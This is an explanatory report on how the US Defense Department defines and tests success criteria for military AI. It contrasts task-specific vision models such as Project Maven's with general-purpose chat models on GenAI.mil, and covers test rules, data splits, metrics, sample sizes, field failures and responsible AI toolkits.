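# Success Criteria for Military AI: Task-Specific Models and General-Purpose Models

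## What a success criterion is and how the Pentagon tests what it buys

A success criterion for a military AI system is a testable statement of what the system must do, how well and under what conditions. In the United States, the Department of Defense issues these statements. In September 2025, an executive order by President Trump added the name Department of War, which many newer documents use. Vincent (2026) notes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that an official change of name needs an act of Congress.

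The department buys very different kinds of AI models. One model, for example, might find vehicles in drone video. This kind of work goes back to Project Maven, which the department set up in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group, Maven used convolutional neural networks, which are well suited to images, to recognise and classify targets in large volumes of battlefield data.

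The Pentagon also buys chat models for all its staff, who can use them on GenAI.mil, a website it opened in December 2025. Google Cloud (2025) announced that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, had chosen Gemini for Government as the site's first model, for 3 million civilian and military personnel. The site grew out of a $200 million contract with Google Cloud in July 2025, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*, and xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar deals that month. The department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026.

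In a made-up example, the unit that wants the vehicle finder asks for a model that finds at least 90% of the trucks in daylight video shot from below 3,000 metres, with no more than one false alarm in every ten detections. The 90% is a threshold, the minimum acceptable value of a measure. Trucks, daylight and the height limit define the operational envelope, the declared range of tasks, inputs and conditions in which the department approves the system for use. The tester also needs a test oracle, a way to determine whether an output is right. Here the oracle is a set of video frames on which people have already marked every truck, so the tester can score the model by counting the trucks it found and its false alarms.

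The chat model is harder to test because its stated purpose is broad. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes a release that describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, covered one such use. A report to Congress has no answer key, since two experienced staff officers could write quite different reports that are equally good. A fluent report can also contain a wrong budget figure. A tester could check the figures against their sources by rule, but would need experts to judge the rest, and experts are slow, expensive and likely to disagree. It is also unclear whether the threshold should be one wrong figure per report, one per hundred reports, or something else, and the operational envelope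 includes nearly anything that 3 million people might type.

Most of what the department has published about the chat models concerns security and usage rather than the accuracy of their answers. In its launch announcement, the War Department (2025) stated that Gemini draws on Google Search "to ensure outputs are reliable", but gave no figure for reliability and no method for measuring it. The announcement did give a security level. All tools on GenAI.mil are certified at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, and ChatGPT joined them after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. That certification determines which data staff may put into the system and has no bearing on whether the answers are correct. The other published number is usage, which passed 2 million users in one week, according to Graham (2026),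 in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Secretary Pete Hegseth had told every member of the department to log in and work the tool into their routines "immediately", so the count partly reflects people following an instruction.

### Why a training objective is not a requirement

The vehicle finder is a narrow model, which its developers build and train for one defined task. Gemini and ChatGPT are general-purpose models, also called foundation models. Developers train them on broad data, and customers then use them for many tasks. The Belfer Center traces these models to the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

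Both kinds have a training objective, a quantity that the training process pushes up or down by adjusting the model's internal numbers. For the vehicle finder, this is roughly the mismatch between the boxes that the model draws around objects and the boxes that people drew. For a language model, in the first and largest stage of training, it is the error in predicting the next word. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be only part of a word.) For a text of T words, training lowers the quantity

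L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and the sum runs over all the words in the text. With natural logarithms, a word to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a word to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. A low L therefore means that the model is rarely surprised by text like its training data.

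The formula does not measure whether a sentence is true or whether a logistics plan would get fuel to a battalion. Predicting a false sentence that appears often in the training data lowers L just as well as predicting a true one. Developers add later stages of training, in which people rate answers or a program checks them, and these bring the model much closer to what users want. But developers choose the targets for these stages largely with a commercial market in mind, and the targets do not define what a particular military user needs, even when the model scores highly on them.

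A requirement starts with a mission that somebody has to carry out. For a narrow model, the requirement and the training objective are similar, since the same kind of labelled frame can be used for training and testing. They still differ, because a training objective may count a missed fuel truck and a missed missile launcher as equal errors, and a commander would not. For a general-purpose model, someone has to connect the training objective to the requirement for each use.

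### From requirement to fielding

The department has a well-worn path for supplying that link. Its main rules for the later part of the path date from December 2024: an instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), and a companion manual on test planning, the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024). (Test means collecting evidence about a system's behaviour, and evaluation means judging that evidence against stated criteria.)

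The users' side of the department, typically the service or command that needs the system, writes the requirement. For a large program, this is a capability development document, which includes the key performance parameters, the capabilities that the system must have. Software programs can work from a shorter statement of needs. A process called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System governed the larger documents until the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced it on January 15, 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers. The 2024 manual is therefore out of date on this point.

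Each program has an integrated test team with users, testers, intelligence staff and, where appropriate, specialists in AI and statistics. Before planning any tests, the team helps develop the requirements and confirms that they are measurable, testable, justifiable, achievable and relevant to the mission. CDAO issues guidance on how to define testable requirements for AI-enabled systems and how to test them. The team should not accept a requirement such as "helps staff write faster" until somebody has specified which staff, what writing, and how much faster at what level of error.

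**Planning the tests.** The program manager, who answers for the program's cost, schedule and performance, sets up the test team, finds the money and time for testing, and develops the test and evaluation master plan with the team. Under the Department of Defense manual, the plan has three parts:

- The opening part covers the mission, the expected environment and threats, the system itself and its performance requirements, along with who does what and who holds the data.
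- The middle part is about evidence. It matches each coming decision to the data which that decision needs, then describes every test event, with its conditions, sample size and entry conditions, and admits the limits of the testing.
- The last part covers resources, such as the items to test, the ranges, the people and the budget.

A threshold means little without a sample size. If the vehicle finder detects 91 of 100 marked trucks, it beats the 90% threshold in that test, but its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. With 910 of 1,000 trucks, the range narrows to about 89% to 93%, which still includes rates below the threshold. The manual also requires contracts for AI systems to let testers see documentation of the training data and the results of the developer's own evaluations.

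Who approves the test plan depends on the program. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent overseer of operational testing, keeps an oversight list, mainly of programs that are large, critical to a mission or of high interest to Congress. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 173 systems on the list at the end of September 2025. DOT&E must approve the plans for these programs before operational testing can start. For other programs, the plan is approved by the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may move to its next phase.

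During **developmental testing**, the contractor and government testers look for faults and check that the system meets its specification (verification). They might run the vehicle finder on thousands of labelled frames, varying the height, weather and camera, and send it back for repair if it fails on snow. They do this early because a redesign is still fairly cheap.

**Operational testing.** Each military department has an operational test agency that reports to the head of the service, not to the program manager. It tests the system the department means to field, in realistic combat conditions and with trained, typical military users, to judge whether the system serves its purpose in its real setting (validation). The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would have in real operations, since a system that works when its own engineers run it may not work for a tired soldier.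 For the vehicle finder, the agency would want ordinary analysts at their usual workstations and an opponent who hides trucks under trees and interferes with the video link.

The test agency and DOT&E each analyse the results, and for programs on its list DOT&E also sends an independent report to the Secretary's office, the milestone decision authority and the defence committees of Congress. The milestone decision authority then decides whether the program proceeds. A major weapon passes through Milestone A (maturing the technology), Milestone B (full engineering development) and Milestone C (limited production) before the decision on full-rate production. Software moves through a series of releases instead, but it also needs an initial operational test to support fielding. DOT&E can hold up a test by refusing to approve the plan, but under the instruction the decision authority must only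 consider DOT&E's reports and need not follow them.

How the department buys something affects what testers examine. When it buys a service, the master plan covers mainly cyber risk and whether the service works with other systems, and includes outcome measures only if the contract is performance-based. If the department treated access to a commercial chat model as such a service, a program could follow the manual without ever measuring the quality of the model's answers.

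### What operational testing judges

Operational testers judge a system on four counts, each "as applicable". The table gives the core of each definition in the Department of Defense instruction, with a plausible interpretation for each of the two purchases.

| | Definition in brief | Vehicle finder | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in realistic conditions | Do analysts locate enemy trucks in time to act? | Depends on the use; no single mission |
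| Suitability | How well the system can be kept in use in the field, including reliability, safety, training and workload | Do false alarms wear the analysts out? | Do users know when to distrust an answer? |
| Survivability | How well the system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission | Does the model work again after a cyberattack? | Can a hostile document misdirect the model? |
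| Lethality | How well an offensive capability can disrupt or destroy its target, including collateral damage | Only as part of a weapon's targeting chain | Seldom applies |

The definition of effectiveness covers the unit equipped with the system, not just the system. A vehicle finder could meet its 90% threshold and still be ineffective because its detections reach the analysts too late or because nobody believes them. Similarly, the manual's measures of suitability include user trust and the "capacity for responsible use". This approach is probably helpful for a chat model, since a poor draft may do no harm if a competent officer rewrites it. But it requires a mission to test against, and a licence for the whole department doesn't specify one.

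Written requirements and careful plans do not guarantee a good result. Of the systems DOT&E could assess in fiscal year 2025, it found 4 of 11 effective, 3 of 13 suitable and 6 of 12 survivable. Over the previous nine years, the shares were 53%, 48% and 30%, respectively. The yearly numbers are small and cover a selected group of mostly conventional programs, so they do not estimate how AI systems would do. But the reasons for the poor ratings were unreliable code, insufficient training and weak defences against cyberattack, which are familiar problems in all kinds of software. DOT&E rated the testing itself fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations, and in 10 of its 28 reports on individual systems it had too little data from early testing to reach a full judgement.

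These rules may change soon, because DOT&E has announced an overhaul of testing policy, guidance and manuals to support faster acquisition. For now, the specific measures for AI are in a separate manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

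## How success is specified for a task-specific model

The best argument for building and testing a model for one task is that the buyer can define failure in advance. Once the trucks in the test frames are labeled, a tester can score a vehicle-detection model on thousands of frames in minutes and repeat the test after every change. If the contract requires the model to find 90% of the trucks and it finds 82%, the contractor can't easily dispute that it fell short.

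A narrow task also lets the tester use ordinary statistics. Someone who knows what kinds of video the model will process can test it on a sample and estimate, within a margin of error, how well it will do on the rest. Nobody knows how to draw such a sample for a chat model. A task-specific model is also easier to fix. If the vehicle finder misses trucks in snow, the developer can collect snowy footage, retrain the model and run the same test again.

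The weaknesses of these models are another reason to keep the task small. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, warns that machine-learning models identify patterns reliably only in conditions like those they were trained in, and that a change as small as a new background colour can hurt their performance. The record of military vision models largely supports this warning, though it is too sweeping for the largest recent models. A buyer who accepts it will declare a small operational envelope, then collect training data and test the model across all of it.

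The drawback is that every task needs its own data, model and test. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Labelling data and staffing a test team for each use would be expensive.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for testing models of this kind. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI. Its definition of reliable AI, one of the five ethical principles it cites, refers to "explicit, well-defined uses". According to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, such manuals state what programs must do and guidebooks explain how. The matching guide for developmental testing is the department's *Developmental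 Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

### Four sets of data

Each program needs a plan for its data, which the manual divides into four sets. The right-hand column shows how the vehicle finder's data would be divided, using invented numbers.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it | Vehicle finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it. Testers may not use it to judge operational performance. | Developer and testers | 50,000 labelled frames from past flights |
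| Validation | The developer uses it to check learning and to choose settings | Developer and testers | 5,000 other frames from the same flights |
| Test | Developer and testers use it to find what the finished model can and cannot do | Developer and testers | 5,000 more frames, possibly from the same flights |
| Independent test | Testers use it to judge how the model would perform in operations | Testers only | Frames from new flights over new terrain, some of them corrupted |

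("Validation" has a narrower meaning here than in "verification and validation". It refers to tuning the model during development, for example by changing how fast it learns.)

The fourth set is needed because a model's score on the third, the test set, can be too high. Consecutive frames from one flight look almost identical. If one frame goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the model can score well because it has already learned that road in that light. The developer also holds the test set and can try 20 versions of the model on it. Some of the best version's lead will be due to luck, even if nobody meant to cheat.

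The independent test dataset therefore shares no item with the other three, and the developer never receives it. It draws on existing military scenarios, such as those the department uses for defence planning, and allows for faulty inputs. It must also include examples that resemble the training data and examples that do not, so that testers can see how the model performs when conditions change. The program manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the dataset, which should grow over time.

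Two weaknesses remain. The manual doesn't limit how much of the independent set can be synthetic, so all of it could be. If the same simulator produced the snow in both the training and test images, a good score may be weak evidence that the model works in real snow. The hidden data also becomes less secret each time testers explain in detail why a model failed, because the developer learns something about the data from the explanation.

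Testers need to see much of the developer's work as well. The test organisations are supposed to help the program manager write contracts that give them the training and validation data, the model's design and its trained parameters. They also receive short documents called data cards, which describe where a dataset came from, and model cards, which describe what a model can do. This demand is realistic when a contractor builds a model for one military customer.

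### Metrics, and how they depend on rare targets

The test and evaluation master plan must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how the program will derive other metrics that suit its mission. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Precision is the share of its detections that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that it detects. The manual sets no minimum for any of these metrics.

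Suppose that the vehicle finder has 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one in every hundred objects that are not trucks. Its precision then depends on how common trucks are. Let r be the recall, f the false alarm rate and p the share of candidates that are real trucks, where a candidate is any vehicle-sized object that the model has to accept or reject. Then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

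For 10,000 candidates, this gives:

| Real trucks | Trucks found | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (a fifth) | 1,800 | 80 | 96% | 97.2% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 90 | 99 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 10 (one in a thousand) | 9 | 100 | 8% | 99.0% |

Every row describes the same model. On footage of a busy depot, where a fifth of the candidates are trucks, it easily meets the requirement of no more than one false alarm in ten detections. Over open country, where one candidate in a hundred is a truck, more than half of the detections analysts check are false alarms, such as sheds and haystacks. With these error rates, the model meets the requirement only where at least one candidate in eleven is a truck. To meet it over open country, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1%.

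Accuracy rises as precision falls sharply, because every shed that the model correctly ignores counts as a correct answer. In the middle row, a model that never reported a truck would be 99.0% accurate, slightly better than the vehicle finder. An accuracy requirement alone is therefore nearly worthless when targets are rare. A precision requirement needs to state how common the targets will be. A limit on false alarms per hour of video might serve users better, since they can compare it with the time they have for checking.

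### From the model's score to the mission

Commanders want to find an enemy unit, and recall is only a means to that. Suppose that ten trucks pass under the drone and the model detects each one with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. It will almost certainly detect at least one, which is enough if the mission is to learn that a convoy is on the road. The probability that it detects all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the trucks carry missiles and the mission is to account for every one of them, the model needs about 99% recall to succeed nine times out of ten. (In practice, misses come in clusters, because one line of trees can hide a whole convoy. The model would then do worse at the first mission than this sum suggests, and better at the second.)

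The Department of Defense manual describes this step as mapping the model's capabilities to operational and system requirements. But it lists the mapping among the things that model testing "may include", so a program could skip it. The manual also leaves the target figures to the people who write the requirements. Training and checking may continue until the model meets those targets, but if the writers chose 90% because it was a round number, no later step requires anyone to correct it.

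CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, favours revising the metrics during development because technical measures "may not correlate directly to operational performance". Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that an army commander used an operational measure to judge the developers of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. The measure was how efficiently the 18th Airborne Corps could process targets. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. That is an impressive result for the mission, but it doesn't show how many of the model's detections were correct.

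### How many trucks a test needs

The manual calls for scientific rigour and statistical analysis but gives no sample sizes. The smallest test that can support a claim of 90% recall at 95% confidence uses 29 trucks, and the model must detect all of them. Here, 95% confidence means that a model with a true recall of 90% or less would pass at most 5% of the time. A model with a true recall of exactly 90% would detect n trucks in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 trucks and 4.7% for 29.

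For a required recall of R, the number of trucks needed is ln 0.05 / ln R, rounded up, and the model must miss none of them. A requirement of 99% needs 299 trucks, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. That is about ten times the 29 trucks needed for 90%. Each truck must also be a separate case, because 29 frames of the same truck on the same road are closer to one trial than to 29.

A good model will often fail a test this short. If its true recall is 95%, it will detect all 29 trucks only about 23% of the time. Testers can allow some misses if they use more trucks, for example one miss in 46 or two in 61. They need roughly 180 trucks to give a model with 95% recall an 80% chance of passing.

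All these figures apply to one mixture of conditions. Suppose the operational envelope includes three kinds of weather, three kinds of ground, three camera angles and three heights. That makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and testing 29 trucks in each would bring the total to 2,349. Even a model with 99.9% recall would have less than a 10% chance of detecting all of them.

Combinatorial testing, one of the methods that the manual suggests, can make the job manageable. In its common pairwise form, testers assume that most faults come from a single condition or from two acting together, and they choose a small set of combinations that includes every pair of levels. For the vehicle finder, nine are enough:

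| | Weather | Ground | Camera angle | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Road | Vertical | Low |
| 2 | Clear | Field | Oblique | Medium |
| 3 | Clear | Forest | Shallow | High |
| 4 | Rain | Road | Oblique | High |
| 5 | Rain | Field | Shallow | Low |
| 6 | Rain | Forest | Vertical | Medium |
| 7 | Snow | Road | Shallow | Medium |
| 8 | Snow | Field | Vertical | High |
| 9 | Snow | Forest | Oblique | Low |

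Using 29 trucks for each of the nine rows takes 261 trucks, a ninth of the full number. However, the nine rows contain only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three levels. Snowy forest appears once, from an oblique angle at low height. If the model fails on snowy forest only when the camera points straight down, this plan will not reveal the failure.

The operational test agency must also define criteria for judging whether its test data are adequate, and the manual gives two examples. The first compares the test data with the training data, because a test set that closely resembles the training set proves little. The second compares the test data with the place where the system will operate, and checks whether the test data include the combinations of features found there.

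The manual sets no minimum for either measure, and a high figure can hide a serious gap. The vehicle finder's four conditions produce 54 pairs of levels. A test set with no snow could still contain 45 of them, or 83%, but it would not show how well the model works in snow. Averages can hide gaps too. If a model finds 97% of trucks in clear weather and 30% in snow, and a tenth of the trucks in the test set are in snow, its overall recall is 90.3%. The model meets the threshold even though it misses 70% of the trucks in snow.

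### Testing the whole system and watching it in use

Programs may choose how much to test the model by itself, but they must test it inside the complete system. Developers often compress a model to fit the small computer on a drone, and the compressed version may make different errors, so the original's score does not apply to it. The system may also contain several models. If one model finds 90% of the vehicles and another correctly identifies the type of 90% of those, together they find and correctly identify only 81% of the vehicles. The manual tells testers to consider both each model and the combined result.

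Because users are part of the system, the test agency also has to examine how fast the system responds, how often it does things nobody asked it to do, and how well users can predict its behaviour, including when it leaves its expected range. Predictability matters for the vehicle finder because an analyst who knows that it is weak in snow can go back to watching the video. Testers must also attack the system, for instance by corrupting its data (data poisoning) or by showing it objects designed to fool it (evasion), such as a painted tarpaulin that hides a truck from the model.

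Testing continues after a model is fielded. The master plan must contain a monitoring plan, and the program manager must specify which changes will trigger new tests, such as a new camera or a new type of enemy vehicle. Testers must ensure that data drift, a gradual change in the inputs, can be detected promptly. They also support mechanisms that raise an alarm, disengage the system or restore an earlier version. Retraining also requires new tests, because training the same design twice on the same data can produce two different models.

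Recall is harder to monitor than the manual suggests. An analyst can check each truck the vehicle finder reports, so the unit can keep a running estimate of precision, but nobody routinely counts the trucks the model misses. To estimate recall in the field, people would have to search randomly chosen frames from scratch, which is the work the model was supposed to take over.

The department does not appear to have revised the manual since December 2024. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, shows changes to other manuals as late as July 10, 2026, but none to this one. Pressure for a revision is growing. In the subtitle of *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), GAO states that the department "Needs to Update Policies", and DOT&E has announced an overhaul that may also affect this manual.

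The manual has changed less than the institutions and processes around it. According to DAU, the department has replaced its old process for joint requirements, and the manual depends on requirements for its target figures. CDAO, which issued the guidance on testable requirements, has since become the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its department-wide efforts to test major weapons, and the manual's demanding procedure needs people to carry it out.

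### How narrow vision models have failed

Most public evidence on military vision models in use comes from journalists and officials' remarks. These accounts include some figures but rarely give the threshold a model had to meet before deployment, so readers can seldom compare a field score with the corresponding test score.

Project Maven fielded its first models at the end of 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that, a week into combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes a much worse start. Special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped somewhat, and during one raid it detected a person in the bushes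 whom the human screeners had all missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

These accounts may concern different places and different versions of the software, but both could also be true of a single model. For example, if 100 of 1,000 objects are real targets, and a model is right about 80% of the targets and 80% of the other objects, its accuracy is 80%. Yet it produces 80 correct detections and 180 false ones, so 69% of its detections are wrong. A developer could therefore report good accuracy for a model that an operator who had to check every detection might well stop using.

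*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, describes a 2021 Air Force experiment using remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental target-recognition program performed well when it searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. Its accuracy fell to about 25% when it searched for several missiles in data from another sensor, which was almost directly overhead. The score from the first sensor was probably sound, but it applied only to that sensor and angle.

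Simpson was more worried that the program was 90% confident in its answers. A well-calibrated model that reports 90% confidence is right about nine times in ten. If a unit saves time by checking only detections below 80% confidence, the wrong detections that a badly calibrated model reports with high confidence go unchecked. The metrics named in the manual do not include calibration, although a program could add it.

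A 2026 Air Force Times article attributes the 25% figure to "real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The testing worked in the sense that it exposed the model to a sensor and an angle that its training had not covered, as an independent test dataset should, before anyone relied on the model. Simpson blamed the training data. Better data may be hard to get, since there are far more pictures of pedestrians from every angle than of Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images.

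The best-known case is Maven's poor performance in snow. According to the Kyiv Independent, which cites Bloomberg, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's AI was right about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. Air Force Times reports similar numbers, which it attributes to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, but it describes them as rates for identifying objects in general, with the AI falling below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Both accounts rely on Bloomberg, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Neither gives a sample size or a human score for snow. People probably do worse in snow too, so the gap between 84% and 30% may exaggerate the model's disadvantage.

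In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains where the weakness came from. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officers set up a targeting cell in Europe with AI that nobody had adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Maven's earlier deployments had included Somalia and Afghanistan. A model could have met every threshold for finding people and pickup trucks in those countries and still have been unfit for finding a column of tanks near Kyiv. The manual's answer is to include unfamiliar conditions in the independent test dataset, but this requires someone to anticipate those conditions.

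The repairs that followed support the case for narrow models. The officers gathered more satellite images and had the companies retrain the models overnight. By May, Kraus recounts, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, with 267 on its busiest day. In a smaller case that Probasco found, soldiers noticed that a model did worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. Repairs were quick because the task was clear and users could see the errors. The improvements may not have lasted, though. If Bloomberg's snow figures date from shortly before its 2024 report, the model was still weak in snow after two winters of war.

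An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A recall figure from a test range applies in the field only if the targets there look like those in the test, and the enemy has good reason to disguise them.

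Putting a model on a weapon adds further problems. According to Bateman and Manson, the Pentagon tried to adapt Maven models, built to detect objects such as tanks in satellite images, to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. Developers trained them on a huge amount of data from the Indo-Pacific region, and a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025 showed that they could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. The effort still failed, in Manson's account, partly because engineers struggled to fit the software to many different drones, the models never arrived on time, and some drone companies preferred their own models. A recall test on stored video of destroyers would not have revealed these problems.

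## What the responsible AI toolkits ask for

The department's AI testing manual excludes generative AI, so a team that wants to field a chat model has to look elsewhere for help defining success. CDAO has published two toolkits the team could use, one for AI in general and one for generative AI. They cover most of the questions behind a good success criterion, such as what the task is and which errors matter most. But the team still has to choose its own measures and thresholds, and the toolkits have no legal force of their own.

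### From five principles to two toolkits

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. The Department of Defense's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, the online guide to the first toolkit, gives their full wording. In brief:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgement and care, and they remain answerable for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to keep unintended bias to a minimum.
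- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology well enough, and can audit its methods, data sources and design.
- Reliable: each system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: each system fulfils its intended functions and can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

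The principles apply to office work as well as combat, and none of them contains a number. A project team can't do much with them directly, because there is no obvious test for whether a vehicle finder is "responsible".

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum and added six priority areas, called tenets. In June 2022 the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided the work under these tenets into 64 lines of effort. Brooks, the Pentagon's lead scientist for responsible AI tools, lists the tenets in the briefing *The DoD’s Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, cooperation with others at home and abroad, and the workforce. Requirements validation, which means ensuring that AI systems match operational needs, is the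 tenet closest to success criteria.

The strategy assigned tasks to offices rather than project teams. According to GAO, one of the first lines of effort to be finished was for each military service and agency to name or hire people to lead its responsible AI work. Project teams had nothing to fill in until CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. The toolkit builds on worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and on a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

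The department handled generative AI separately. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima to study the technology and recommend how to use it responsibly. A later department memorandum, known as "Guidelines and Guardrails", gave the services and agencies guidance on the technology's risks. The U.S. Marine Corps used the risks identified in the memorandum to define which tools its own rules cover. On December 11, 2024, CDAO launched the Generative AI Toolkit to put the memorandum into practice.

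### What a project team does with a toolkit

The first toolkit is a web application built around an assessment called SHIELD, an acronym for six steps. The right-hand column of the table shows each step applied to the same worry about the vehicle finder.

| Step | What the team does | Vehicle finder |
|---|---|---|
| Set foundations | Finds the laws and policies that apply, and writes each risk down as a short "statement of concern" | "The model may miss trucks in snow" |
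| Hone operationalizations | Decides how to measure whether it is dealing with each concern | Measure recall in snow separately |
| Improve and innovate | Chooses tools and fixes | Collect snowy footage and retrain |
| Evaluate progress | Measures how well the fixes worked | Repeat the test in snow |
| Log for traceability | Checks the documents and records lessons for other teams | Add the new footage to the data card |
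| Detect via continuous monitoring | Watches for declining performance in use | Search a sample of winter video for missed trucks |

For each item, the toolkit also shows who does the work, who approves it, who helps, whom to consult and whom to inform, so an engineer can filter out questions meant for a lawyer. It lists more than 70 tools, most of them open-source software, for jobs such as finding bias in data or explaining a model's output. By the end, the team should have a worksheet of concerns, an impact assessment, a data card and a record of its tests.

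Some questions are labeled "GATE". The Department of Defense guide recommends that a team address all of these before moving to the next stage of development, and a shorter edition of the toolkit consists almost entirely of them. Brooks describes gates as "recommended considerations". The whole process is voluntary, so a team can proceed with a gate question unanswered without breaking the toolkit's rules.

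The newer toolkit has the same structure as the earlier one and much of the same content, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). It adds new or changed questions, 33 more tools and a prescreening guide that helps users decide whether generative AI suits their operational need. The guide is a sensible place to start, but it works only for a team that has a specific need in mind. On GenAI.mil, the department gave its staff access to a model first and left them to find uses for it.

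### Following "governable" to the point where it needs a number

The guide uses object detection to show how a principle becomes something a team can measure. Being governable includes being able to detect unintended consequences, so the toolkit offers tools that estimate how competent a model is on a given input. Some measure the model's uncertainty, and others detect inputs unlike its training data (out-of-distribution detection).

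In one common method, software turns each video frame into a list of numbers and measures how far that list lies from those of the training frames. Any frame beyond a chosen cutoff counts as unfamiliar and goes to an analyst. Suppose that the vehicle finder has never seen snow and processes 10,000 frames, of which 500 are snowy. With invented but plausible error rates, three cutoffs might give these results:

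| Cutoff | Snowy frames flagged | Ordinary frames flagged | Frames for analysts to check | Snowy frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 475 (95%) | 1,900 (20%) | 2,375 | 25 |
| Middle | 400 (80%) | 475 (5%) | 875 | 100 |
| High | 300 (60%) | 95 (1%) | 395 | 200 |

At ten seconds a frame, the low cutoff gives analysts about six and a half hours of work and the high one just over an hour. Somebody has to decide whether 175 more snowy frames are worth the extra five and a half hours, and how many misses in a week would justify switching the model off. The software can't make either decision, because both depend on how many analysts the unit has and what happens if a truck gets through.

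The toolkit's questions bear on these decisions but leave them to the team. The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, which contains the questions for the second SHIELD step, has teams consider what failures they expect, how they will detect them, and whether they have a process for stopping the system or going back to an earlier version. Another question is whether all requirements have suitable "benchmarks of success and failure", but it doesn't set the level, so a team could answer yes with a benchmark of 95% or 50%.

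For the vehicle finder, the toolkit offers several kinds of measure but no threshold, and it recommends a decision without requiring one. This is tolerable for a narrow model because the team knows what the model is for and can test each cutoff on labelled frames, and a commander can choose between the rows of the table.

The same questions are much harder to answer for a chat model. The table compares some of them for the vehicle finder and for a chat model like the ones on GenAI.mil.

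| Question, in brief | Vehicle finder | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| What specific task does it perform? | Finding trucks in daylight video | Drafting, planning, summarising and whatever else users try |
| Are correct answers available? | Yes, people can mark the trucks | For a budget figure, yes; for the quality of a plan, only expert opinion |
| Which kind of error is worse? | A missed truck, if it carries missiles | An invented fact, an omission or a needless refusal, depending on the use |
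| How will anyone detect errors? | Analysts check detections and search sample frames | Users may notice, if they know the subject |
| Can the team stop it or go back? | Yes, it can reload the earlier model | It can block access, but needs the vendor for an older version |

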